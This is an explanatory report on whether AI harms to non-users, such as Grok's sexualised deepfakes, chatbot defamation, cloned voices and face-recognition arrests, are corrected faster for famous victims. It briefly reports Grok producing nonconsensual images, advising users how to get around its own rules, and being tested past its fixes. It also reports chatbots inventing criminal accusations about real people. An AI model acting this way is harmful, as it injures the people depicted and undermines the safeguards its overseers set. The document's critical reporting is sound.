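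At least 35 US attorneys general also wrote to xAI in January, asking it to remove the existing images and let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content (Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Virginia alleges in its complaint that the companies profited from the abuse by charging for the image tools, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The company says it acted promptly once it learned of the misuse.

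### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was the first of these three regulators to reach a conclusion. On 11 June 2026 he found that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's images to make sexualised deepfakes without their consent. The companies answered that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate, but he rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

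Dufresne also found that xAI, in its privacy assessment of Grok, mentioned that people could use the system for sexual exploitation but rated the periodic creation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. xAI did not assess the Grok account on X separately because it considered the account just another way to reach existing features, even though private fakes became public through that account. After the scandal, X wrote in its own assessment that the episode showed its response plan was effective. Dufresne disagreed because the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical limits.

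The companies told Privacy Commissioner Dufresne that their measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but gave no baseline figure. He recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine until they could prove that its safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to outside audits and regular reports. He could do little more because Canadian law doesn't let him issue orders (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). He has asked for the power to impose fines. He also objected that the safeguards should have come before the launch, "not after the fact" (Dufresne, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, 2026).

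Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to block its site. By mid-October 2026, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued even a provisional decision.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. It is investigating whether X assessed Grok's risks and sent the Commission a report on them before adding Grok to the platform, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The case was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law over images of child abuse, it will struggle with any harm that is less clearly illegal.

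Meanwhile, people kept finding cases where the fix failed. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that in February Reuters got Grok to make sexualised images even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. A male reporter at The Verge found that Grok would still undress him (Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*). Virginia's investigators say that Grok sometimes advised users how to get around its rules. These tests show that the fix was incomplete, but not how often it failed, so they don't contradict the large improvement that AI Forensics measured on X.

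### What made xAI act?

Having a famous victim did not guarantee a quick correction. In August 2025, a major technology publication reported that xAI's Grok had made fake videos of Taylor Swift, and xAI's best-documented response that week was to give more people access to the tool. When Microsoft faced fakes of Swift in 2024, it changed its product within five days. Swift was no less famous in 2025, so the difference most likely lies in the companies. But the cases also differed in how many people saw the fakes. Tens of millions had seen the ones from 2024, while a reporter made the Grok videos as a test, so xAI could have treated them as a product flaw with no victim yet.

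The number of images mattered, but perhaps only indirectly, by making the problem impossible for governments to ignore. xAI had known about the problem since 28 December and let the total climb into the millions. The traffic may even have been welcome, since X's head of product boasted on 6 January of record engagement, without mentioning the images.

xAI seems to have taken images of children more seriously than images of celebrities. In August Grok would undress Swift but not a child, so xAI had some protection for children from the start. The first apology in December was also for a picture of two girls. Still, xAI took another 11 days to impose the first limit, which left the feature open to subscribers.

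Threats from regulators fit the timing best. The first limit came a day before Ofcom's deadline or, by some accounts, on the day, and the second came two days after Ofcom opened its formal case. The remedies also differed by country. xAI promised to block some images only where they were illegal. Later, after pressure from Ofcom, it restricted pornographic content on the separate Grok service for people with British IP addresses. A fake harms a woman just as much in a country with weaker laws, so these differences are hard to explain except by legal risk. In Canada, where the commissioner could not issue orders or fines, the companies rejected his main demand.

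xAI could reply that it had started work on 28 December and needed the time to build better filters. That may be true of the filters, but it is a poor explanation for the paywall, which needed no new way of recognising a sexual image. The timing can't settle the matter, because the press, the bans, the complaints about children and the regulators all arrived within about two weeks. The regulators were themselves responding to news reports, and might have moved more slowly without the pictures of children.

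Fame does not seem to have been necessary either. Ofcom and the European Commission opened their cases over images of women and children in general, and the January limits gave Jane Doe the same protection as Selena Gomez. Celebrities were among the victims, so nobody can prove xAI would have acted as fast without them. But when Swift was the only person in the news, she didn't get even the incomplete fix that thousands of unknown women got in January.

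## Does the same gap appear in harms other than sexual images?

AI systems can also harm non-users by making false accusations about them, imitating their voices or leading police to the wrong person. Prominent people who were falsely accused have mostly got a response sooner than ordinary people, but the response seldom helped anyone else. A fake of the US president's voice led within weeks to a new rule that also covers ordinary families. No famous person is known to have been jailed over a mistaken face-recognition match, so those arrests can't show whether fame speeds up correction. They do show how slow correction can be when all the known victims are ordinary.

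### False accusations by chatbots

Chatbots sometimes generate false statements that read like facts, known as hallucinations. In autumn 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, found that Google's language model Gemma had falsely accused her of sexual misconduct and linked to fake news articles. Google offered Gemma through AI Studio, its website for developers. On 31 October Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive, and within hours Google announced that it was pulling Gemma from the site, according to Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Google was vague about its reasons, but the timing suggests that the letter prompted the removal. Google's response was faster than Microsoft's, which took five days to change Designer after the Swift images spread.

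Google had not repaired Gemma, though. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that developers could still use the model through its API, which lets other software send it requests. The withdrawal was therefore more like an app store dropping a nudify app than a source fix. Google said in its defence that it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. On 21 November Blackburn complained in a second letter that Google had failed to respond meaningfully, according to her office's statement, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

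Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who is also well known, sued Google nine days before it withdrew Gemma. He alleges that Google's AI products falsely called him a convicted criminal and accused him of sexual assault, among much else. Google does not contend that the statements are true, but it asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case. The judge refused in July 2026, nine months after Starbuck sued (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026)).

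Blackburn had questioned a Google representative about both her case and Starbuck's at a Senate hearing, so her power as a senator may have mattered more than her fame. The fix she got was also easier for Google, which could take Gemma off a developers' website with little disruption. Starbuck's case also involves Gemini, Google's main chatbot, which it could hardly switch off.

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in 2023 from Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia. Members of the public told him that ChatGPT's answers listed him among the guilty parties in a foreign bribery scandal, when he had been the whistleblower. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reported on 5 April that he might sue. He gave OpenAI 28 days, and it agreed within that time to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain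 names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024).

That same month Jonathan Turley, a law professor and Fox News contributor, wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about him and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He never sued, and he says OpenAI never contacted him. Yet by early December 2024 ChatGPT cut off any conversation that mentioned his name. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know when this began, so the correction may have taken from a few days to about 20 months.

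Arve Hjalmar Holmen lives in Norway and has never been a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the story included his real home town and the correct number of sons. On 20 March 2025, noyb, an Austrian nonprofit that brings privacy cases, filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority. According to that complaint, Holmen had complained to OpenAI and got a "template-answer" (noyb, 2025).

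Holmen was technically a user, since he typed the question himself, but being a customer did not get him a better reply. He feared that other people would see such an answer and believe it, which could also happen to someone who had never opened ChatGPT.

Norway's authority has since passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing. The law may be part of the reason for the delay. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that regulators first have to decide whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data, which may depend on whether it appears factual or fictional.

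Hood waited less than a month and Holmen has waited far longer, but they wanted different things. Hood wanted ChatGPT to stop producing the accusation, which a filter could achieve. Holmen asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model so that it is accurate about him, and noyb also suggested a fine. Hood threatened a defamation suit with a deadline, and the threat made international news. Holmen's complaint relies on European privacy law and a regulator with no such deadline. Hood was only a local politician, so the threat and the publicity probably helped him more than any fame he already had.

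Holmen's wait was shorter if it is measured to when the false answer stopped. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web for information about people. That happened before noyb filed the complaint, and there is no sign that OpenAI added web search because of him. noyb has blacked out the date on which Holmen wrote to OpenAI, so the number of days he waited is unknown. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

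### What a name-specific block leaves in place

The filter OpenAI used for Hood blocks specific names. The model generates its answer as usual, but separate software checks the text before the user sees it. If the text contains a listed name, the software replaces the answer with an error message and ends the chat.

The block doesn't change the model. The listed names didn't trigger it when Ars Technica tested them through OpenAI's API, so another company's chatbot built on the same model might still have produced the bribery story. The block also stopped ChatGPT from correctly describing Hood as a whistleblower, and it didn't protect anyone else about whom ChatGPT might generate a false story.

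Blocks can also inconvenience people who share a blocked name. ChatGPT refused to discuss "David Mayer", a name that hundreds or thousands of people may have, until OpenAI removed the block in December 2024 and called it a glitch. A teacher with a pupil named David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, who works on prompts at Scale AI, showed that someone could stop a chat by hiding the name in faint letters in a picture. A website owner could perhaps keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

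It is not clear how people got onto the list. Besides Hood, Turley and Mayer, it included the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the Italian data protection expert Guido Scorza and someone named David Faber. Scorza had written about using European privacy law to delete his data. Zittrain had not complained and did not know why he was on the list. But the name of Mark Walters, an American radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, was not blocked.

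Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* argues that blocking a name may be the cheapest way for a company to avoid nuisance legal threats. That would explain Hood's quick result, but it does not fit the cases of Zittrain or Walters. Most of the people on the list whom reporters could identify were prominent, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI favoured prominent people. Internet users found the list by trying names, and they would have been far more likely to try a Harvard professor's name than an unknown Norwegian's.

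Public figures have also had trouble getting false information corrected rather than just blocked. In April 2024 noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. noyb objects that blocking leaves the false information in the system, and that nobody can be sure it is gone unless the whole model is retrained.

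Web search is closer to a source fix, because it gives the model something to base its answer on, whoever the question is about. But it doesn't prevent every error. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, draw on web pages, yet they falsely associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. None of the linked pages made that connection. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies.

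The publishers sent Google a formal demand to stop, got no adequate response, and won a temporary injunction in court. According to an account quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), the judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court held that this did not excuse a false claim. The publishers were businesses that could pay for a lawsuit, though they were not celebrities. Holmen may not be able to pay for one.

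In Canada, regulators have obtained changes for people who did not sue. Privacy commissioners opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023 and found in 2026 that it had broken privacy laws, partly because ChatGPT's users had no way to correct or delete their data. According to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*, OpenAI agreed to explain better how users can challenge inaccurate answers. It also agreed to test whether its models refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives who are not public figures themselves, but this commitment does not cover children without a famous relative.

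### The cost of an easier lawsuit

On paper, American defamation law favours people who are not famous. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that whoever published the statement knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A private person generally has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Supreme Court justified the difference in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) on the grounds that private people have less access to the media to answer a false statement and have not chosen public life.

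Proving what a company knew about a chatbot's output is awkward. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses one of Starbuck's arguments for actual malice, which relies on what the chatbot allegedly revealed about its maker. A private plaintiff could avoid having to prove actual malice, but might still lose. In the Walters case, ChatGPT told a user that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 and found that the company had not even been negligent, after its expert testified that it led the industry in trying to reduce such mistakes. The court also held that OpenAI's warnings about inaccurate answers meant a reasonable reader would not take the output as fact.

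If other courts follow that reasoning, the easier test will barely help a private person. The Delaware court has not ruled on how Google's disclaimers affect Starbuck's case, because it first wants evidence of which users saw them.

Private victims may also find it harder to prove damage, even when it is serious. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* advises lawyers to collect evidence that the false statement caused real-world harm and that other people relied on it. Starbuck can point to two people who asked him whether the claims were true. He also cites an output from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure Google calls unreliable. Few people are likely to ask a chatbot about a private citizen, and those who do, such as an employer or a new neighbour, may never mention it to him.

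Hood later dropped his claim, telling The Courier that he couldn't afford to spend tens of thousands of dollars on it and that "cost was a huge factor". His claim was under Australian law, but American lawsuits are expensive too. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have little reason to take a case with small provable losses, so a private person may have the better legal claim and still be unable to bring it. Hood did get his filter by threatening to sue, but the same threat might not have worked for someone newspapers wouldn't write about.

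### Cloned voices

On 21 January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received an automated phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary election. Eighteen days later, on 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, ruled unanimously that automated calls with AI-generated voices were illegal. Swenson (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the ruling relied on a 1991 law against junk calls that use artificial or recorded voices.

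The FCC, however, had already opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, and 26 state attorneys general had sent comments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024). FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel proposed the ruling about a week after the Biden call. The call probably made the decision faster, but the FCC was already working on the question and could apply an existing law without waiting for Congress.

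Scammers also call ordinary families, imitating the voice of a son or granddaughter who is supposedly in trouble and needs money at once. In a statement quoted in OPB's *The FCC says AI voices in robocalls are illegal* (2024), Rosenworcel listed the extortion of "vulnerable family members" before the imitation of celebrities and the deception of voters. The ruling also gave state attorneys general more power to pursue voice-cloning scams, according to Route Fifty's *FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal* (2024). Unlike OpenAI's block on Hood's name, this remedy did not depend on who the victim was.

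The FCC's ruling may still have done much less for families than for voters. A robocall campaign reaches thousands of people and leaves records with phone companies, while a scammer may call one grandmother once. In New Hampshire, state authorities were already investigating a Texas-linked operation when the FCC ruled, and the FCC had issued a cease-and-desist notice that week. Extorting a grandmother was already illegal, so banning the cloned voice helps her only if somebody can find the scammer. Jon Polly, who chairs a technology group at the security professionals' association ASIS International, expected robocall victims to find the new rule difficult to enforce (ASIS International's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*). The ruling also applied only to callers, so it did not require anyone to change the cloning software.

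It is uncertain how much money families lose to scams that use cloned voices. Victims can rarely tell whether they heard an AI voice or a human impersonator on a bad line, so ordinary fraud reports are a poor guide to these losses. Without reliable counts from before and after the February 2024 ruling, nobody can say whether it reduced them. The Biden case therefore supports only a limited claim about fame. A fake of a president's voice days before a vote drew a very quick response, but the threat to the election may have mattered as much as whose voice it was.

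### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Police use face-recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. The software returns the people who look most similar, but the suspect may not be among them. An officer can then make a wrong match worse by including that person's photograph in a set shown to a witness. The witness may pick him because he resembles the suspect, which is also why the software returned him.

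In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft of watches he had not committed, in one of the first clear cases of a wrongful arrest involving face recognition. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), he at first wanted only an apology and a change in how the police used the technology, but he ended up suing. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, says on its page *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the detective left out facts the magistrate needed before approving the arrest. Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time.

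The city settled on 28 June 2024, almost four and a half years after the arrest. It paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because a witness picked them from a photo lineup generated by the search. The police chief had already announced new policies in August 2023, after a woman eight months pregnant said police had wrongly arrested her, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Williams had become the public face of the problem by the time he settled, but the attention did not bring him a quick remedy.

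Detroit's rules apply only in Detroit. About two months after the settlement, police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon at his home on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles away. He had never been to the town, according to the suit he filed in June 2026, which Common Dreams describes in *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but his mugshot is still online.

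Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, fared worse. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve, and by then she had lost her home and car. *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, published by Attack of the Fanboy, quotes the city's mayor as saying that officials "immediately addressed" the errors once they found them. The city publicly acknowledged the errors in March 2026, eight months after her arrest, and Lipps sued in September.

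Written rules don't always prevent these arrests. Lipps's complaint says that North Dakota's policy prohibited officers from relying on face recognition alone, and that the software's vendors tell customers to check every match (Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Two departments saw the same match from Clearview AI's software, but only one pursued her. Police in neighbouring West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing else supported the match. A better program might have produced fewer wrong matches, but an officer could have cleared Lipps by checking where she had been, even with the existing software.

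In 2023, an officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's facial recognition system matched him with a man the casino had banned, even though Killinger was carrying identification in his own name. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened. The city's police had no policy on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

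Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, knew of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States by September 2026. The true number may be higher, because Nate Freed-Wessler of the ACLU says some police deliberately avoid keeping notes on their use of AI. None of those arrested was a celebrity. That may be because police would recognise a celebrity and check the match before arresting them, but with so few known cases it could also be chance.

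A court has now gone further than Detroit's settlement. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud at a bank. He later showed he had not been there. He alleges in his suit that the department's policy allowed officers to treat a face recognition match only as a lead. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the legal immunity that often protects police from such suits. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but it relies on the Constitution, so people in towns whose police have no written policy can use the same argument.

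## Do the press, courts and regulators select for visibility rather than severity?

Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail after a mistaken face-recognition match, while OpenAI paused a voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's four days after it began discussing the voice with her team. Comparisons like this make it seem that external channels respond to attention and not to harm. But it is easy to pick two cases that make the point, so the claim has to take a form that evidence could prove wrong. It has two halves:

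- At equal severity, response rises with visibility. Of two equally bad cases, the better-known one gets a remedy sooner or more often.
- At equal visibility, response hardly changes with severity. Of two equally well-known cases, the worse one has to wait about as long.

The press, courts and regulators select for visibility rather than severity only if they favor visible cases and do not favor severe ones. A regulator might start with the cases in the newspapers but deal with the worst of those first. Attention would then distort the regulator's choices without replacing severity. Visibility should also be measured before the response. A Senate hearing makes a victim better known, so counting the attention that followed it would make it true by definition that visible cases are favored.

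### What editors choose

Editors have far more stories than space. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, read 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers, all from November 2014, and checked each for ten features that might have led editors to choose it. A story could have several. Bad news was the most common, in 442 stories (62%). Powerful people or institutions appeared in 216 stories and celebrities in 145. Another 165 had what the researchers call magnitude, meaning large numbers of people or a large potential impact.

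So editors don't ignore severity, since bad news and magnitude both partly measure it. But less than a quarter of the lead stories had magnitude, the feature closest to a count of victims. Celebrities appeared in a fifth, only slightly fewer, though they are a tiny part of the population. The share also varied by newspaper, with celebrities in 25 of the Sun's 66 stories and 8 of the Daily Telegraph's 63.

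The study covers only stories that the papers printed. To measure how much a famous name improves a story's chances of being printed, researchers would also have to look at the stories that editors turned down.

Other features probably affect ordinary victims more. Surprise was the second most common, in 345 stories. A country's first case of schoolgirls finding fake nudes of themselves is surprising, but the thirtieth is not, even though the harm to each girl is the same. Harcup and O'Neill also added arresting pictures to their updated list of what makes news. A newspaper can illustrate a story about Taylor Swift with a concert photograph, but it usually has no picture of a fourteen-year-old victim that it can decently print.

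Readers may not favor stories about celebrities any more than editors do. In a very small sample of 25 of the year's most shared stories on Facebook and Twitter, celebrities appeared in five, the same share as in the newspapers, and powerful people appeared in only three.

### How an injury becomes a court case

Civil courts hear only the cases people bring to them, so most of the selection happens before anyone sues. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides that period into three steps: naming, blaming and claiming. In naming, a person recognises that something has injured her. In blaming, she decides that somebody else is at fault and that something could be done about it. In claiming, she asks that person or company for a remedy. A dispute that a court might hear exists only if they refuse, or delay so long that it amounts to a refusal.

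Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They could not claim compensation until they came to see this as a disease and held their employer or the manufacturer responsible.

A girl who never learns that someone has made a fake nude of her doesn't know she has been harmed, and if she can't trace the app, she has no company to claim against. Fans found the fake pictures of Swift and journalists identified the tool within days, so she didn't have to do either herself.

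Felstiner and colleagues argue that most injuries drop out during these early steps, and that whether a person's injury does so depends partly on her social position. They therefore doubt that cheaper courts and free legal help would do much for equality, because such reforms help people who already have a dispute and may widen the gap between them and everyone else. The same worry applies to the DEFIANCE Act, since a right to sue doesn't help a girl who doesn't know who made the picture.

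Once a case begins, the more experienced side has an advantage. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) distinguishes one-shotters, who rarely go to court, from repeat players, who fight many similar cases. An accident victim is a one-shotter and her opponent's insurer is a repeat player. The insurer has specialists, knows the court's staff and can tolerate an occasional loss. It can also settle the cases that might produce a bad precedent and fight the ones it expects to win. The rulings that guide later judges therefore tend to favour repeat players, even if every judge is fair.

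Google and OpenAI are repeat players in this sense. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, got a filter on his name but no ruling. OpenAI fought Mark Walters's defamation suit to a judgment that other AI companies can now cite. Galanter would expect this pattern, but Hood dropped his claim because of the cost, and two cases can't confirm a theory that Galanter himself called speculative.

His theory is about resources, and fame matters only indirectly. A film star who has never sued anyone is also a one-shotter, but like Bryan Cranston, she has a talent agency and a union that deal with studios and technology companies all the time.

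Severity can count against a victim. Galanter cites research on car accidents in which insurers overpaid small claims and underpaid large ones, though compensation still rose with the severity of the injury. Small claims cost insurers more to fight than to pay. A badly injured person has a lot at stake and may accept less to avoid the risk and delay of a trial.

Prosecutors, unlike civil judges, choose their cases. Galanter reports one observation that a prosecutor would sometimes take a weak case to trial, and leave any acquittal to the judge or jury, if the offence was serious and had attracted a lot of publicity. Severity and visibility both seem to have influenced that decision.

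### Regulators who wait for an alarm

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways the US Congress could oversee government agencies. In a "police patrol" Congress looks for misconduct itself, and in a "fire alarm" it waits for the people affected to complain. They thought relying on alarms was often sensible, because complaints require almost no time or money from Congress and an agency that expects them may behave better.

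A regulator of technology companies has the same choice, though the original argument wasn't about companies. Spain's data protection agency relied on an alarm when it opened its Almendralejo file after seeing news reports. The method's weakness is that it depends on people who are both able and willing to raise the alarm. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) gives the example of students, who complain to the professor when a teaching assistant gives them an unexpectedly low mark but never when the mark is unexpectedly high. Similarly, the customer of a nudify app has reason to complain only if the app refuses his photograph.

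Too many alarms can also lead people to ignore them. Cameron and Gordon describe research on American courts in which a judge who dissents too readily risks teaching the higher court to ignore him. Staff at report desks who receive thousands of trivial complaints could likewise come to overlook a serious one.

The difficulty of complaining also matters. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, contrasts organised groups with unorganised people. An organised group already understands the subject. It also expects to make more complaints in future, so it has a reputation to protect, which gives officials a reason to believe it. Unorganised people first have to work out what has happened. Legislators can reduce this disadvantage by making complaints easier for the people they want to help.

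None of this requires the victim to be famous. noyb, an organised interest, raised an alarm by filing a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, though it hasn't brought a quick decision. The theory does imply that a severe harm can go unnoticed if nobody affected by it can complain.

### Disaster relief and the Olympic Games

These theories explain how attention could influence officials, but they don't measure whether it does. The best measurement comes from outside AI research. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19% of them.

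Two storms in India with similar tolls drew different American responses. The first killed a reported 250 people and affected 40,000. American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid. About a year later, in May 1999, another storm killed a reported 278 people and also affected 40,000. On the same day, a boy wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and the networks covered the shooting but not the storm. The second storm's victims got no American relief.

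Severe disasters attract both news coverage and aid, so simply comparing disasters with and without coverage would be misleading. Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to get relief, but the difference fell to between 13 and 16 points once the researchers accounted for how many people each disaster had killed and affected. Some of the remaining difference could still reflect suffering that those two numbers don't measure.

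Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for something that changed the coverage without changing the disaster. Their two measures of competing news were whether the Olympic Games were on and "news pressure", the number of minutes the evening news gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. An earthquake in Peru is no less deadly during the Olympics, so if victims get less help then, the most likely reason is that fewer Americans heard about them.

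During the Games, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It needed three times as many deaths as a disaster on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

For news pressure, the ratio was nearly six. Each extra minute on the top three items reduced the chance of relief by 0.78 points, and the busiest period had 9.77 more minutes than the quietest, a difference of 7.6 points. The chance of relief rose by 4.42 points each time the natural logarithm of the death toll rose by one. Making up 7.6 points therefore requires the logarithm to rise by 7.6 ÷ 4.42, or about 1.72, which means multiplying the number of deaths by 5.6.

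News coverage made no difference to whether most disasters got relief, because some were severe enough to get it anyway and many were too small to get it at all. Across all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For borderline disasters, which made the news only when little else was happening, the estimated increase was about 70 points, but the standard error was 25, so the true effect could be much lower or higher.

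This strongly supports the first half of the claim, at least for foreign aid. The main doubt is that officials might also have been too busy during these news periods to declare a disaster, regardless of television coverage. To check this, the researchers excluded the third of disasters that fell in each year's busiest news periods. The estimated effect of coverage was similar but much less precise.

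The same figures count against the second half. A tenfold increase in the number of people *affected* raised the chance of relief by about ten points but the chance of news coverage by only three. Even if every additional news story had led to aid, publicity would explain just three of those ten points. The officials must have learned about the other victims in some other way, and taken them into account. (The severity figures are imperfect, partly because relief workers collect some of them.)

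Television coverage depended much less on that kind of severity. For every person killed by a volcano, about 39,000 had to die in a food shortage for the same chance of coverage, and a disaster in Africa needed 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe. Eisensee and Strömberg quote an American aid chief who explained that famines develop slowly and offer fewer spectacular events to report. Fake nudes in schools are more like famines in this respect, because they affect a few victims at a time in many places rather than all on one day.

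The disaster study provides only limited evidence about AI. It measured whether relief came, not how quickly. The officials were spending public money abroad, where, as the researchers point out, voters know little beyond what the news reports. A company deciding whether to change a product also has to consider its customers and lawyers.

### The two halves in the AI cases

For AI, the evidence that visibility matters is thinner and more mixed. Meta told its Oversight Board that it had used press reports to decide which of two women's fakes to add to a matching bank, so attention changed at least one decision. In the Michigan experiment, though, all the pictures had tiny audiences, and X removed only those reported for copyright infringement. Visibility can speed up a takedown, but so can a copyright complaint, and Swift's experience with Grok in August 2025 shows that visibility doesn't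 always help.

The most suggestive evidence that severity has little effect on response speed is the comparison between Sky and the Swift images of 2024. Both cases made news worldwide, and the Swift images were far worse, yet OpenAI and Microsoft responded about equally fast. But OpenAI had the easier job, and one comparison between two companies is weak evidence. The treatment of children suggests that severity does matter, because platforms and courts give priority to sexual images of minors.

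### Why the record is skewed

Anyone who wants more cases will probably turn to an incident database. These databases are built largely from news stories, so they are a sample of what editors chose, with all the preferences that Harcup and O'Neill describe.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an AI tool harms 10,000 people and 1% of the cases become visible. Suppose also that 80% of the visible cases and 5% of the rest get corrected.

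| Cases | Number | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Not visible | 9,900 | 495 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 575 | 5.75% |

If the database contains only the visible cases, a reader will conclude that society corrects 80% of faults, when the true figure is less than 6%. Adding a random 1% of the less visible cases would still leave the apparent rate at about 43%.

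The extra cases aren't a random sample either, because reporters look for families whom a platform has failed. If every ordinary case in the database had gone uncorrected, ordinary victims would appear to have no chance of correction, when in the example they have one chance in twenty. So the record can make correction look too common overall and the gap between famous and ordinary victims look too wide.

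The table also doesn't show that visibility causes correction. If the 100 visible cases were also the 100 most severe, a regulator who chose cases only by severity could produce the same numbers.

The way cases enter the database can also subtly distort the comparison between a mild harm to a star and a grave harm to a stranger. Suppose a case gets in either because the victim is famous or because the harm is extreme. The database will then include famous people with harms of any severity, but ordinary people only with extreme ones. Without cases of minor harm to ordinary people, nobody can tell whether they got help too, yet the database will seem to show that only stars get help with minor harms.

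### How many children are missing from the record?

The invented 1% may be too high. CBS News found nearly 30 cases of fake nudes in American schools over 20 months, or about 18 a year. If each had as many victims as Almendralejo, where the court counted twenty girls, that would be about 360 children a year.

Surveys give much higher figures. UNICEF studied sexual deepfakes with INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network of groups that fight the sexual exploitation of children. Its estimate of 1.2 million child victims can't be compared directly with the 360, because the two numbers come from different places, but its rates give a rough idea of scale. The highest rate was one child in 25. At a tenth of that rate, a school with 1,000 pupils would have four victims a year. Ninety such schools would have 360, and the United States has tens of thousands of schools.

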